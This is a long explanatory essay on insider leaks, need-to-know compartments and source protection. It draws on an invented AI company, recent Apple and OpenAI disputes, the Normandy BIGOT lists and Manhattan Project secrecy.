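# Insider leaks and source protection in organisations that hold sensitive technical information

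## What is an insider leak, and what does protecting a source mean?

An insider leak occurs when someone with legitimate access to confidential information (an insider) discloses it, deliberately or accidentally, to someone with no authority to have it. Insiders include employees, contractors, business partners and officials. Governments, armies and companies try to prevent leaks by limiting who knows what, and they try to trace the leaks that still happen. Most of them also depend on sources, which are people or technical methods (such as a tapped radio link) that supply information and whose exposure would cause harm or end the supply. Protecting a source means keeping others from learning who or what it is. People who trace leaks and people who protect sources have conflicting aims for many of the same records.

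### A leak at an invented company

Suppose a company called Larch is a frontier AI developer, meaning it trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Its researchers find a new way of ordering training data that makes a training run a third cheaper. Forty employees know how it works. In early June, a news site accurately describes the method in two paragraphs.

Larch gave access to information on a need-to-know basis, which meant that access depended on a person's task and not on rank or general trustworthiness. The engineers who ran the training could therefore see the method, but the head of sales could not. The method, its code and its test results formed a compartment, a defined body of information open only to the forty people on its own access list. The directors, who had to approve the budget, received a sanitised summary, which gave the conclusion they needed, that the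 next run would cost a third less, without describing the method.

The pool of possible leakers is everyone who could have disclosed the item, including people who learned of it informally. The security team starts from the access list, but the list is too short. It leaves out a contractor who repaired the server that holds the code, two people who knew the method but whom Larch removed from the list after they left in April, and a colleague on another team who heard the idea explained over lunch. The full pool in this case is at least forty-four people.

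Larch also has an access log of who opened the design document, and it lists twelve people for the fortnight before the article. Larch had given its team leaders marked copies, with small differences in wording that would identify the recipient if the text was published, but the reporter paraphrased it. The head of security proposes using a canary trap (also called a barium meal) next time, which means giving each suspect a different version of some detail and seeing which version gets out.

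One of the twelve is an engineer who opened the document for her own reasons. She thought the method made the model's faults harder to detect, and in the last week of May she reported this to a regulator. She has never spoken to a reporter. She is a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation. Her report is confidential because the regulator knows her name and must not reveal it. It would have been anonymous if even the regulator could not tell who had written it.

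Larch might be looking for a leaker who does not exist. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a legal study of how the US government handles leaks of national security information, quotes a Pentagon official who told Congress in 1980 that some apparent leaks have no single leaker, because a good reporter has assembled them from pieces of information, some of them public.

### Whose permission counts

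Pozen notes that scholars and journalists have no settled definition of a leak. His working definition is narrower than the one above. It covers only targeted disclosures in which a government insider who expects to stay anonymous goes outside formal processes to give a journalist information that law, policy or convention generally protects. He excludes disclosure to foreign powers, which he classes as espionage. This definition suits a study of Washington and its press, but a company with a valuable technique needs the wider one, because a rival that quietly receives the technique may do the company more damage than a newspaper would.

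The awkward word in any definition is "authority". At Larch the employer decides who may see the method, but the employer is not the only one with a say. A law may entitle a regulator to information whatever the company thinks, and then the engineer's report is not a leak at all, although her managers may well call it one. (Which reports the law protects is a question for later.)

Permission can also cover only some information. Frontier developers increasingly work with outside evaluators, independent organisations that get access to a developer's models or records to assess their safety. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in certain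 categories such as model architectures, the internal designs of its models. An Anthropic employee can therefore discuss permitted topics with a METR researcher, but would be leaking if they told the same researcher about a model's architecture.

### Who receives the information

What an organisation can do after a leak depends largely on who receives the information. If a newspaper publishes a method, every rival learns it at once and nobody can make it secret again, but the company knows that it has a leak. A competitor has every reason to keep quiet, so Larch might notice nothing for a year except that the competitor's costs had fallen. A court could then still order the competitor to stop using the method.

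Like a competitor, a foreign state stays quiet, but it is mostly beyond the reach of such a court and may keep getting information from the same insider. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* adds that a member of the Saudi royal family, with whom the engineer often communicated, had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. If these allegations are true, it is hard to say whether the case belongs under foreign states or competitors, and an investigator would have to prepare for both.

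Regulators and outside evaluators usually have no commercial use for a secret and have some duty to guard it, so disclosure to them does less harm to the company's competitive position. It may still harm the company a good deal in other ways if what they learn is embarrassing or shows that the company broke a rule. A secret can also reach the public by accident, through a conference slide, a folder with the wrong sharing setting, or a loud conversation on a train. In these cases the company does not know who received the secret, or whether anyone did.

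### Why insiders disclose

Motive matters mainly for prevention. The best-known list of motives is the political scientist Stephen Hess's 1984 typology, which Pozen summarises. Some officials leak out of self-importance or to earn a reporter's goodwill. Others want to help or hurt a policy, settle a grudge, test public reaction to an idea, or reveal an abuse. Pozen adds inadvertent leaks. Hess's list omits money, presumably because the list concerns leaks to the press. Money matters much more when the recipient is a competitor or a foreign state.

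Leaks from an organisation with technical secrets can usefully be divided into those motivated by money, ideology, grievance or conscience, those caused by carelessness, and authorised briefings presented as leaks. Ideology and conscience are easy to confuse. An insider who acts from conscience objects to a particular act or danger, whereas an ideological one serves a cause or a country, or rejects the institution as a whole. How much the person took is some evidence of which motive they had. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the *New York Times* the 7,000-page Pentagon study of the Vietnam War, held back four volumes on diplomacy because he thought their release would do serious harm. But motives mix, as Hess said, and a person with a real safety concern may also have been passed over for promotion.

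Nobody has good numbers on how common each motive is. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42 per cent of the senior US officials who replied said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. Their most common reasons were to correct false information, to draw attention to an issue and to build support. Only half of those approached replied, and the survey's questions were not specifically about classified material. Pozen also reports that journalists and officials consistently say that leaking is far more common at the top than lower down, and that most leakers have no interest in exposing wrongdoing. This testimony comes from one city and one trade, but it should make Larch's security team hesitate before starting with the unhappy engineers.

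An authorised briefing is not a leak by the definition above. Suppose Larch's chief executive described the method to the reporter to impress investors. An inquiry into the forty would then frighten many staff without finding a culprit. Pozen calls such a disclosure a plant, and he coins the word "pleak" for the large middle ground between plants and leaks, where a senior person has some licence to talk but nobody approved the particular remark. He suggests judging how authorised a disclosure is by how close the speaker is to the President, how well the disclosure fits what the President wants, and how likely the President would be to approve of this official releasing it in this way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, said that "someone at my level never leaks". On Pozen's reading this was close to literally true, since what Brzezinski told reporters would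 generally have counted as authorised.

Pozen uses this to help explain why the US government had brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the ninety-six years from the Espionage Act to 2013. He thinks this is partly deliberate. If officials punished every real leak, readers would conclude that any anonymous disclosure that still appeared was a plant, and plants would stop working. The political scientist Sagar (2013) disagrees. He argues that legal and technological limits that outsiders underestimate have left the executive branch unable to stop leaks, and that political pressure on elected leaders has made it unwilling to. The small number of prosecutions fits both accounts, and Pozen concedes that he cannot directly establish what many of the people involved intended. Whichever account is right, Larch needs to ask its executives and its press office what they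 said before it asks anybody else.

Motive and recipient together point to quite different first steps:

| Motive and recipient | Sensible first step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money, competitor | Cut off access, preserve evidence, go to court | A court can still stop the rival from using the method |
| Money or ideology, foreign state | Call the authorities before confronting anyone | The insider may still be active, and a warning gives time to destroy evidence |
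| Grievance, press | Find the person and look into the grievance | The story is out, but the next one is preventable |
| Conscience, press | Investigate the danger, and ask why internal channels failed | Punishment alone leaves the danger in place |
| Conscience, regulator | Answer the regulator and leave the reporter of the problem alone | The regulator may be entitled to the information, and a hunt may itself break the law |
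| Conscience, outside evaluator | Check what the agreement and past practice allowed | Each side may honestly have understood the permission differently |
| Carelessness, the public | Take the material down and fix the setting | Harsh punishment encourages people to hide mistakes |
| Authorised briefing, press | Close the inquiry | There is no leaker |

The difficulty is that Larch has to choose a first step before it knows the motive, and often before it knows the recipient.

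### Files, know-how and names

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are stored as a file. Larch can keep the file on a few guarded servers, restrict which programs may read it, and watch for large transfers. A thief has to copy the file out, which for a large model means moving a lot of data.

The data-ordering method is another matter. It is an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, explain why such things resist being locked up in one place. A single training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as something its developers remember. An intruder can copy the code, a visitor can photograph the document, and a friendly stranger at a conference can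 get the developers talking. Locking any one of these away leaves the others where they were. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even something as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could have escaped through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (That is expert judgement about what could happen, and no count of what has.)

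A company therefore has to protect know-how in two ways, by hardening each place where it is kept and by reducing the number of places and people that hold it. Need-to-know rules and compartments serve the second aim, which is easy to neglect. At OpenAI, anybody with access to the code could see the technical details of many of the company's projects, according to people familiar with its practices cited by NDTV. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so Larch has to protect its weights file to protect its method.

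Know-how is also harder to trace than documents, because explaining an idea aloud leaves no record, while copying a file may leave a log entry. Pozen expects leaks of documents to come mostly from junior people, because journalists will believe a senior official without seeing the document. If that is also true in companies, monitoring files will tend to catch junior staff and miss executives. American courts have also disagreed about the distinction between documents and know-how. One federal appeals court held that the general theft statute does not cover "intangible goods", while several others have applied it to confidential information in any form.

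A person's identity is the third thing to protect. A name is even shorter than a training method, and other people can work it out from material that does not contain it. If the regulator writes to Larch and mentions a test result that only five people had seen, it has narrowed the search for the engineer to five people. The harm also falls on her, not on whoever was careless. Larch's method will lose its value once rivals find something better, but being identified may harm her for as long as she works in the industry. US law has a separate criminal prohibition on disclosing the identities of covert intelligence officers, agents, informants and sources.

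### Two sides of source protection

When an intelligence service talks about protecting sources, it means its own sources, such as an agent in a foreign ministry or a cipher it has broken. A company has similar sources, including the employee who warned security about a colleague, or a detection tool that works only while nobody knows about it. In both cases, the organisation keeps the source secret so that it can go on receiving information.

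Journalists, regulators and internal investigators protect people who give them information, often about an organisation that is trying to find out who talked. Their reason is much the same as an intelligence service's: people stop talking to those who expose them. Pozen estimates that roughly two dozen American journalists have gone to jail over several decades, usually briefly, for refusing to name a source. Sometimes the same organisation is both protecting a source and searching for her, as when its ethics office has promised an employee confidentiality and its security office is trying to identify her.

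At Larch, the leaker was the colleague who heard about the method over lunch. He never opened the design document, so he was not among the twelve people in the access log, but the engineer was. When the security team checked those twelve for outside contacts, it found her calls to the regulator, and she looked like the obvious suspect. Although the log was accurate and the team acted in good faith, the team exposed a whistleblower and missed the leaker.

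A real dispute at OpenAI has some of the same features. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company opened an inquiry after a news site published a story in September 2026 about the design of OpenAI's latest model. Security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher, who had also helped METR to investigate an incident at the company. OpenAI then fired all three. It told AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*), and it denies having punished them for raising safety concerns. The three say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes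 a letter in which they deny being the source of the story. The outside researcher also denies being the source. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, so outsiders have little they can use to check either account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

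## How do organisations limit who can see confidential material?

After its leak, Larch starts another secret project, a new way of training models to write software. Of the company's 300 staff, 60 will work on the project in some way, but only 12 need to know the full method. Larch has to decide exactly what is secret, give access only to the people who need it, and remove that access when each person's task ends.

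### Deciding what is secret

Larch begins by listing what it needs to protect. The document that describes the method clearly belongs on the list, but a rival could learn a good deal from other records too. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI over hardware designs, claims many kinds of information as trade secrets. As well as circuit designs and manufacturing processes, they include the names of specialised suppliers, the approaches Apple's engineers tried and rejected, and information about who works on which project, which a competitor could use to choose whom to recruit. A plaintiff has reason to make this list long. Larch had forgotten its own failed experiments and adds them, since knowing which ideas do not work would save a rival much of the search.

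Larch then grades each item by how much harm its disclosure would do. RAND's five insight security levels are instead based on the strength of the attacker that the protection should withstand. Grading concentrates effort on the items that matter, but staff are tempted to grade too high, because a cautious grade rarely gets anyone into trouble. According to an appendix to the report of a US commission on government secrecy (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), the American system declined largely because it had "grown to grotesque proportions". If half of Larch's documents carry the top grade, staff who handle them all day will probably stop taking special care with any of them.

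The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, famously used compartments, and OpenAI has a version called "tenting". An organisation that uses compartments has to decide what to put in each one. A compartment that is too wide admits people who need only part of what is inside, but one that is too narrow hides faults that arise between two teams' work. Larch puts the method, the code and all the test results in one compartment and the schedule for its computers in another, because the people who book the computers don't need to know what the computers will run.

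The compartment gets a codeword, Heron, so that staff can book rooms, label files and charge costs without revealing the subject. However, anyone who uses the codeword sounds authorised. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, used an internal code name in job interviews to ask about an unannounced product. OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

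Finally, Larch makes one person, the owner, responsible for deciding who enters Heron. Without an owner, requests go to the IT desk, which can grant access but can't judge whether someone needs it. Larch also lets a second senior person see the list and overrule the owner, because the obvious choice of owner is the project's lead. A lead under deadline pressure will tend to admit anyone who offers help, and may also be the person whose decisions a worried employee wants to report.

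### Admitting people

To judge a request for access, the owner of the material needs to know the task and an end date, as in "check the test results until 30 June". "Works with the Heron team" is too vague. People usually get around this step by using their rank, because junior gatekeepers find it awkward to refuse a senior colleague. Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Sues Employee for Stealing Trade Secrets* describes Apple's case against Simon Lancaster, a materials specialist who resigned in 2019 after almost twelve years. Apple alleged that he used his seniority to get into meetings and documents outside his job, and passed what he learned to a journalist in return for favourable coverage of a startup and other benefits.

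Assistants are easy to miss when drawing up an access list. If a director is on the list and an assistant reads the director's email, the assistant has the same access without approval. Larch should make a deliberate choice between adding the assistant to the list and keeping Heron out of email.

The owner then briefs each new member on what is secret, who else is on the list, where they can discuss it and how to report a mistake. Each member signs an agreement. This prevents honest misunderstanding, and the company can enforce the agreement in court, but it won't stop a determined leaker. Apple's standard agreement forbids staff to use or disclose proprietary information without written consent, except as their work requires, and the ban continues after they leave.

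Broad confidentiality wording can stop people from discussing things they have a right to discuss. Chris Baker, a lawyer who represented a dismissed Google employee, makes this complaint about technology companies generally in Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018). A briefing can reduce the problem by listing what staff may still say and to whom. Apple's head of security did some of this at an internal briefing in 2017, according to The Outline's *Leaked recording*. He told staff that they could discuss their pay and bad bosses with outsiders, and could talk to law enforcement if the company was breaking the law.

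### Keeping everyone else out

Larch now has to enforce the list on its computers. Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs, so everyone with the role "training engineer" can open the training code. It is simple to run and avoids a build-up of individual permissions that nobody remembers granting. But most of Larch's training engineers do not work on Heron, and people who change jobs often keep their old role's permissions.

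Attribute-based access control checks facts about the person and the request each time someone asks for access. Larch's rule might be to open a file only if the person is on the Heron list, the end date of their task has not passed, and they are using a company laptop inside the office. This would keep out an engineer from another project and a Heron engineer on a home computer. The rule depends on accurate data. If someone enters an end date that is too late, the system will keep admitting a person whose task has ended, without raising an alarm.

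Temporary access suits occasional work. An engineer repairing a server, for example, gets access for two hours. It then expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove it, and a password stolen the following week won't give access to the server. However, the engineer still has enough time to copy a document during those two hours.

The most serious gap is usually the access that system administrators have. Someone who manages storage can often read every file on it, add an account to the access list, or restore an old backup elsewhere. Larch can encrypt the Heron files with keys that the storage administrators do not hold, but then somebody has to administer the keys. Two-person approval helps because no administrator can release a key or change the access list without a colleague's agreement. The two could still collude, or the colleague could agree without looking, which I would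 guess is more common in any busy office.

Larch lets members read the only complete written description of the method in a supervised reading room, with their phones left outside. This prevents photographs and bulk copying, but members can still remember what they read, which matters a great deal for an algorithmic insight that takes two minutes to explain.

None of these tools can stop staff from revealing confidential material in conversation. In 2017, Apple designated hallways and the lobby as "red zones" where staff should not discuss work, and restricted talk about unreleased products to people cleared for them. Managers can teach staff these habits, but a computer cannot enforce them.

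Larch also logs each time someone opens, copies or prints a Heron file. The log does not block access, although people who know about it may be more careful. Larch keeps the log on a system that the Heron administrators cannot alter, because they have the widest access and could otherwise erase the evidence of using it.

### Taking access away

Access lists grow because adding a name solves an immediate problem for someone, and removing a name doesn't. Larch's owner reviews the list each month and removes everyone whose task has ended. Removals are riskiest when people are leaving the company, and two of Apple's recent lawsuits show how removing their access can fail.

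In June 2025 Apple (2025) sued Di Liu, an engineer on its Vision Pro headset. When he resigned in October 2024, he said he wanted more time with his family, so Apple let him keep his access for the standard two weeks' notice. According to the complaint, he already had a job offer from Snap, which makes competing glasses, and three days before leaving he copied thousands of files to his personal cloud storage. Apple says it would have ended his access immediately if it had known about the offer. Its procedure therefore depended on departing employees being honest about their plans. Logs on his laptop showed which folders he had selected, but only after he had copied the files.

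The complaint against OpenAI concerns a different engineer, Chang Liu, who left Apple in January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop, found in February that he could still reach Apple's file storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple blames a previously unknown authentication bug. OpenAI says former employees commonly retain access because Apple manages departures badly. On either account, Apple's systems did not enforce its rule that access ended on departure. A company can easily check for this problem by trying to log in with a departed employee's account.

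OpenAI also published messages in which an Apple employee kept asking Chang Liu about his old work for weeks after he had left, and apparently sent him a schematic. In March a third person in one of these conversations wrote "this is highly irregular" and asked to leave it. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and nobody in them asks him to download anything from Apple's storage. Still, they show that disabling a former employee's account does little to stop colleagues from texting him when they need an answer he knows.

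No court has decided who is right. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI agreed at a hearing on 14 October 2026 not to use the disputed information while the case continues, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI also has to collect forensic images of devices belonging to 14 employees. Hours earlier, OpenAI had made a similar accusation, that an employee who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

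### Who sees what on Heron

The other 48 people on Heron work from sanitised summaries, without seeing the method. Larch writes a separate summary for each group, because a single summary would have to include everything that any group needs.

| Group | People | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who develop the method | 7 | The full document, in the reading room, and the code |
| Engineers who write the code | 3 | The same |
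| Safety testers assigned to the method itself | 2 | The same |
| Engineers who run the training | 18 | A program they can run but not read, with operating instructions |
| Data staff | 12 | The format and quantity of data required |
| Other safety testers | 8 | A summary of how the trained model's behaviour may change |
| Hardware and finance staff | 6 | Dates, costs and the number of chips |
| Lawyers and senior managers | 4 | The purpose, the expected benefit and the known risks |
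| Everyone else | 240 | Nothing |

Two of the twelve full places go to safety testers because the engineer was worried about Larch's earlier method. A tester who had only the inventors' summary could hardly have checked whether the method hid faults, because the inventors may have missed the problem or left it out.

Larch approved twelve people to read the document, but others may also be able to open it. If three storage administrators and two people who run the backups can open the files, seventeen people have access, and five of them were never briefed. Encrypting the files and keeping the keys elsewhere brings the number back to twelve, as long as everyone who holds the keys is among those approved.

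The summaries also reveal a little about the method. The data staff know what goes in, the training engineers know how long a run takes, and the finance staff know what it costs. None of these facts reveals the method on its own, but a capable person who learned all of them from colleagues might guess a good part of it. The owner should therefore read the summaries together before sending them out and consider what someone could work out from the full set.

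### The BIGOT lists

The Allies used an access list of this kind for the Normandy landings of June 1944. According to the Royal Museums Greenwich catalogue record for *General outline of Operation Neptune section 2 to 6*, a set of naval orders, the Allies adopted a clearance called "Bigot" to limit access to a smaller circle of people. The more colourful details come from families, collectors and dealers, and deserve some caution.

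Planners of the Normandy invasion stamped BIGOT on documents that gave targets, landing zones or the size of the forces, and people on the distribution list were called "bigoted". Only a small share of those who worked on the invasion were on a list. In *Artifact W2-10*, Farmer describes a copy of the list for 83 Group, an air force formation. The most junior officer on it was her husband, a flying officer included because he worked on maps and plans. This is a clear example of need-to-know, since many people of higher rank must have been left off.

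The Allies used tools similar to several in Larch's procedure. Staff had to hold a Bigot identity card to see the maps, according to The Liberation Trilogy's *I Could Cheerfully Shoot the Offender*. Old Nautibits, a private collector's site, describes a set of documents all marked "Copy No. 72", so that each set had its own number. The Allies also printed the main intelligence briefing book, issued in late April 1944, in small numbers, according to the dealer Barry Lawrence Ruderman Antique Maps.

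The list proved useful that same month, when German vessels off the coast of Devon attacked a rehearsal for the landings and killed hundreds of men. Laurenceau writes in *Operation Bigot* that ten officers carrying Bigot documents went missing in the Channel and that the Allies later found their bodies. According to Barry Lawrence Ruderman Antique Maps, Eisenhower, the supreme commander, ordered the search himself to make sure that the Germans had not taken any of the ten alive. If they had, the Allies would have had to abandon the plan. Because the Allies had a record of who held the secret, they knew which ten men to look for and could check whether it had been lost.

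Access lists could not hide what anyone could see from a coastal road, so the Allies also had to ban visitors from a long stretch of the British coast. When Churchill objected that the ban was irksome, the responsible committee sent him a page listing secret equipment, including the artificial harbours, that would probably not stay secret without it. The landings did surprise the Germans, but nobody can credit the lists alone, since the same naval orders include a feint towards the Pas de Calais.

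### Apple's product secrecy

Apple has the best-documented system of any company here, partly because its lawyers have repeatedly described it in court. An employee can work on a secret product only after being "disclosed" on it, which Apple says requires a demonstrated business need. Project files are open only to disclosed staff who are currently working on the project. Badges may open only certain buildings or areas, depending on a person's team and role. Suppliers must sign confidentiality agreements, and they track sensitive components until they are scrapped. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so Apple's lawyers will naturally describe the system at its most rigorous in a complaint.

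According to the 2017 briefing, Apple's worst leaks for years were parts stolen from Chinese factories, especially metal enclosures, which show what a product will look like. In 2013 the company bought back about 19,000 stolen enclosures before it announced the iPhone 5C, and another 11,000 before the phones shipped. Its security chief, David Rice, said that thieves took 387 enclosures in 2014, 57 in 2015 and four in 2016, out of 65 million made that year. Guards at 40 factories were checking people in and out 2.7 million times a day.

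Rice also said that in 2016 Apple's campuses leaked more than its entire supply chain for the first time. He more or less acknowledged that this was because factory leaks had fallen so far, not because headquarters had become worse. Campus leaks are harder to prevent because a guard can find a metal part hidden in a shoe but not information an engineer remembers. For the campuses, Apple placed secrecy specialists inside some product teams and relied on investigators after leaks occurred. One inquiry took three years. A frontier developer's problem is much more like that of the campuses than that of the factories, so the fall from 387 to four is not much of a guide to what it could achieve.

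All of these figures come from Apple, as do the better-known ones in its 2018 memo to staff, which Fortune published in full. In the memo, Apple said it "caught 29 leakers" in 2017, 12 of whom were arrested, and warned that leakers may struggle to find another job. The 29 included employees, contractors and people at suppliers. The memo does not give the number of leaks that year or the number of leakers Apple failed to identify, so nobody can use it to work out how likely a leaker was to get caught. It also does not give the number of arrests that led to convictions. Apple meant the memo to frighten people, so it had reason to choose its strongest figures.

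In one case described in the memo, an employee told a reporter about a confidential meeting on Apple's software plans. Hundreds of engineers had attended the meeting and thousands more had received details of it. Apple found and fired the employee, who told investigators he had not expected to be discovered. But the restriction had already failed by then, since sharing the details with thousands of people hardly limited who could see them. The memo and the recording of the 2017 briefing also reached reporters.

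In July 2025 Apple brought another lawsuit, against Michael Ramacciotti and Jon Prosser, who had published videos recreating the design of its unreleased iOS 26 software. According to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Let Jon Prosser Formally Contest iOS 26 Leak Lawsuit* (2026), Apple alleges that Ramacciotti secretly got into an Apple engineer's iPhone and showed Prosser the software in exchange for payment. Apple fired the engineer, although he was authorised to have the phone. If the allegation is true, the software leaked from an authorised device in a place where Apple's badges and guards did not apply. A rule keeping the software on Apple's premises would have prevented this, but would have made testing less realistic.

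Jon Prosser missed his deadline to respond to Apple's trade secrets suit, and the court entered a default against him, which a judge agreed to set aside in June 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Judge agrees to set aside default entered against Jon Prosser*). Apple wants a trial in June 2027, but Prosser has asked for about a year more (Levytam, 2026, *Jon Prosser Seeks One-Year Trial Delay in Apple Trade Secrets Case*). In another suit, from August 2025, Apple accuses a former employee of taking secrets to the Chinese phone maker Oppo. Oppo asked the judge to release it from the case because Apple had not alleged that Oppo received any secrets (Law360, 2025).

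These lawsuits are a skewed sample of Apple's leaks. The company can sue only when it has identified someone, and the complaints against the two departing engineers rely heavily on what Apple found on its own laptops and servers. An engineer who described a product to a new employer from memory would have left much less evidence.

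## What did compartments achieve and cost in wartime and intelligence work?

The best evidence on compartments comes from the Manhattan Project and three large leaks of American secrets since 2010, because governments sometimes publish a full account of how their secrecy failed, usually after a scandal, and companies seldom do.

### Groves's rule

Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartments "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. He also thought that scientists who could see each other's work would get distracted by problems that interested them but didn't help build the bomb.

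The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building or running plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Bill Wilcox, who went to Oak Ridge as a chemist in 1943, recalls in the museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006) that he worked with uranium, codenamed "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment. Many people learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

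Groves ran his security staff in much the same way. John Lansdale, a lawyer turned Army major, asked each regional command for an officer who would report to him instead of to the officer's own general. Lansdale then reported to Groves, according to a counterintelligence history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A local commander therefore did not have to learn what his subordinate was guarding.

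Compartments did not stop people on the Manhattan Project from talking. The Army's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Another passage from the same history, quoted in Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked*, describes the 1,500 as investigations of "loose talk" or leakage, so some of them may have found nothing. Even if all 1,500 leaks were real, neither Germany nor Japan appears to have learned what the project was building. Compartments probably helped, because someone like a pipefitter could reveal only the details of his own work.

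Secrecy also let Groves choose sites and spend money with little regard for the political objections that a peacetime programme would have met. This presumably got the bomb built sooner, but it also meant that hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to object to anything in it.

### Open discussion at Los Alamos

The scientists resented the rule, and at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, they partly defeated it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, insisted that the work needed a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss each other's problems. Groves disliked the idea because it would let many people learn much of the design. They settled on making Los Alamos, in effect, one large compartment, fairly open inside its fence and closed to the outside, with censored mail and restricted travel. Scientists with a white badge could hear about almost any part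 of the work.

Events in 1944 suggest that Oppenheimer had a point. That summer the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group confirmed that plutonium from the project's reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design then planned. The laboratory had to switch to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Nuclear physicists, explosives experts and mathematicians had to solve this together in about a year, and it is hard to see how they could have done so if each had known only their own part. But nobody ran the project with a compartmented laboratory for comparison, so any estimate of the time that openness saved is a guess.

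Openness also gave spies access to more secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to America with a British team and joined Los Alamos in August 1944. Groves's staff had relied on British assurances that he was trustworthy. His job was to calculate how implosion would behave, which required knowing the design. He had previously worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and took that knowledge with him. In 1950 he confessed to passing information on both subjects to the Soviet Union. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he had given a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and the main dimensions.

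Theodore Hall was much more junior. He arrived at Los Alamos at eighteen, straight from Harvard, and worked on experiments that measured how well implosion compressed a metal core. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he offered the Soviet Union what he knew. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Both men gave away information they needed for their own work, so neither had to break into anything.

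The colloquium did let people like Fuchs and Hall hear about work outside their own groups. But even the strictest reading of Groves's rule would have put Fuchs on the access list for implosion, the laboratory's most valuable secret. A stricter laboratory might have kept him from learning some other things, but it could have withheld the central design only by finding someone else to do his calculations.

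David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union and was as willing to talk as Fuchs, but he knew far less. He worked in a shop that made parts for implosion experiments, and he handed over mostly rough sketches and things he had overheard.

Army investigators caught neither Fuchs nor Hall during the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atom Bomb Espionage* reproduces the official historians' praise for the investigators' "skill and ingenuity" and describes agents posing as men of all occupations, one as a hotel clerk. American codebreakers in the Venona programme identified both spies years later from Soviet cables.

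### The hazard at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge the same rules put workers in danger. The plants there separated uranium-235, the form the bomb needed, from the rest of the uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If enough uranium-235 is in one place, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a chain reaction depends heavily on what surrounds it. A bare ball of the metal needs about 50 kilograms. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so less than one kilogram dissolved in water can be enough. An accident of this kind at Oak Ridge would have released a burst of radiation that could kill people standing nearby, but it would not have destroyed the site like a bomb, contrary to some retellings.

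The best-known account of the episode is *Los Alamos from Below*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave about thirty years later. Feynman loved a good story, and he probably polished the dialogue. According to him, the Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded that the Oak Ridge plant was safe because it would never hold that much enriched material at once. The people at the plant did not know about the effect of water.

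Segrè went to Oak Ridge to check how the plant was testing its samples. He saw workers wheeling around large containers of uranium nitrate dissolved in water and learned that they meant to handle the enriched material the same way. He also saw many boxes of uranium stacked in one room. Oppenheimer had physicists at Los Alamos work out what quantities were safe, and in 1944 he sent Feynman to the plant. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* also attributes the trip to plant officials' lack of up-to-date safety information.

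Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* quotes Feynman as saying that things were "even worse" than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes in one room but missed another stack in the next room, against the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so two stacks that were each safe could be dangerous together.

An officer told Feynman not to explain the danger to the plant's staff. Oppenheimer had expected this and had told him to reply that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the hazard worked. The officer gave way. Feynman then told the plant's technical staff how neutrons cause a chain reaction, why water made it more likely, how far apart to keep the material, and which substances absorb neutrons. He did not have to explain how the bomb worked to do this.

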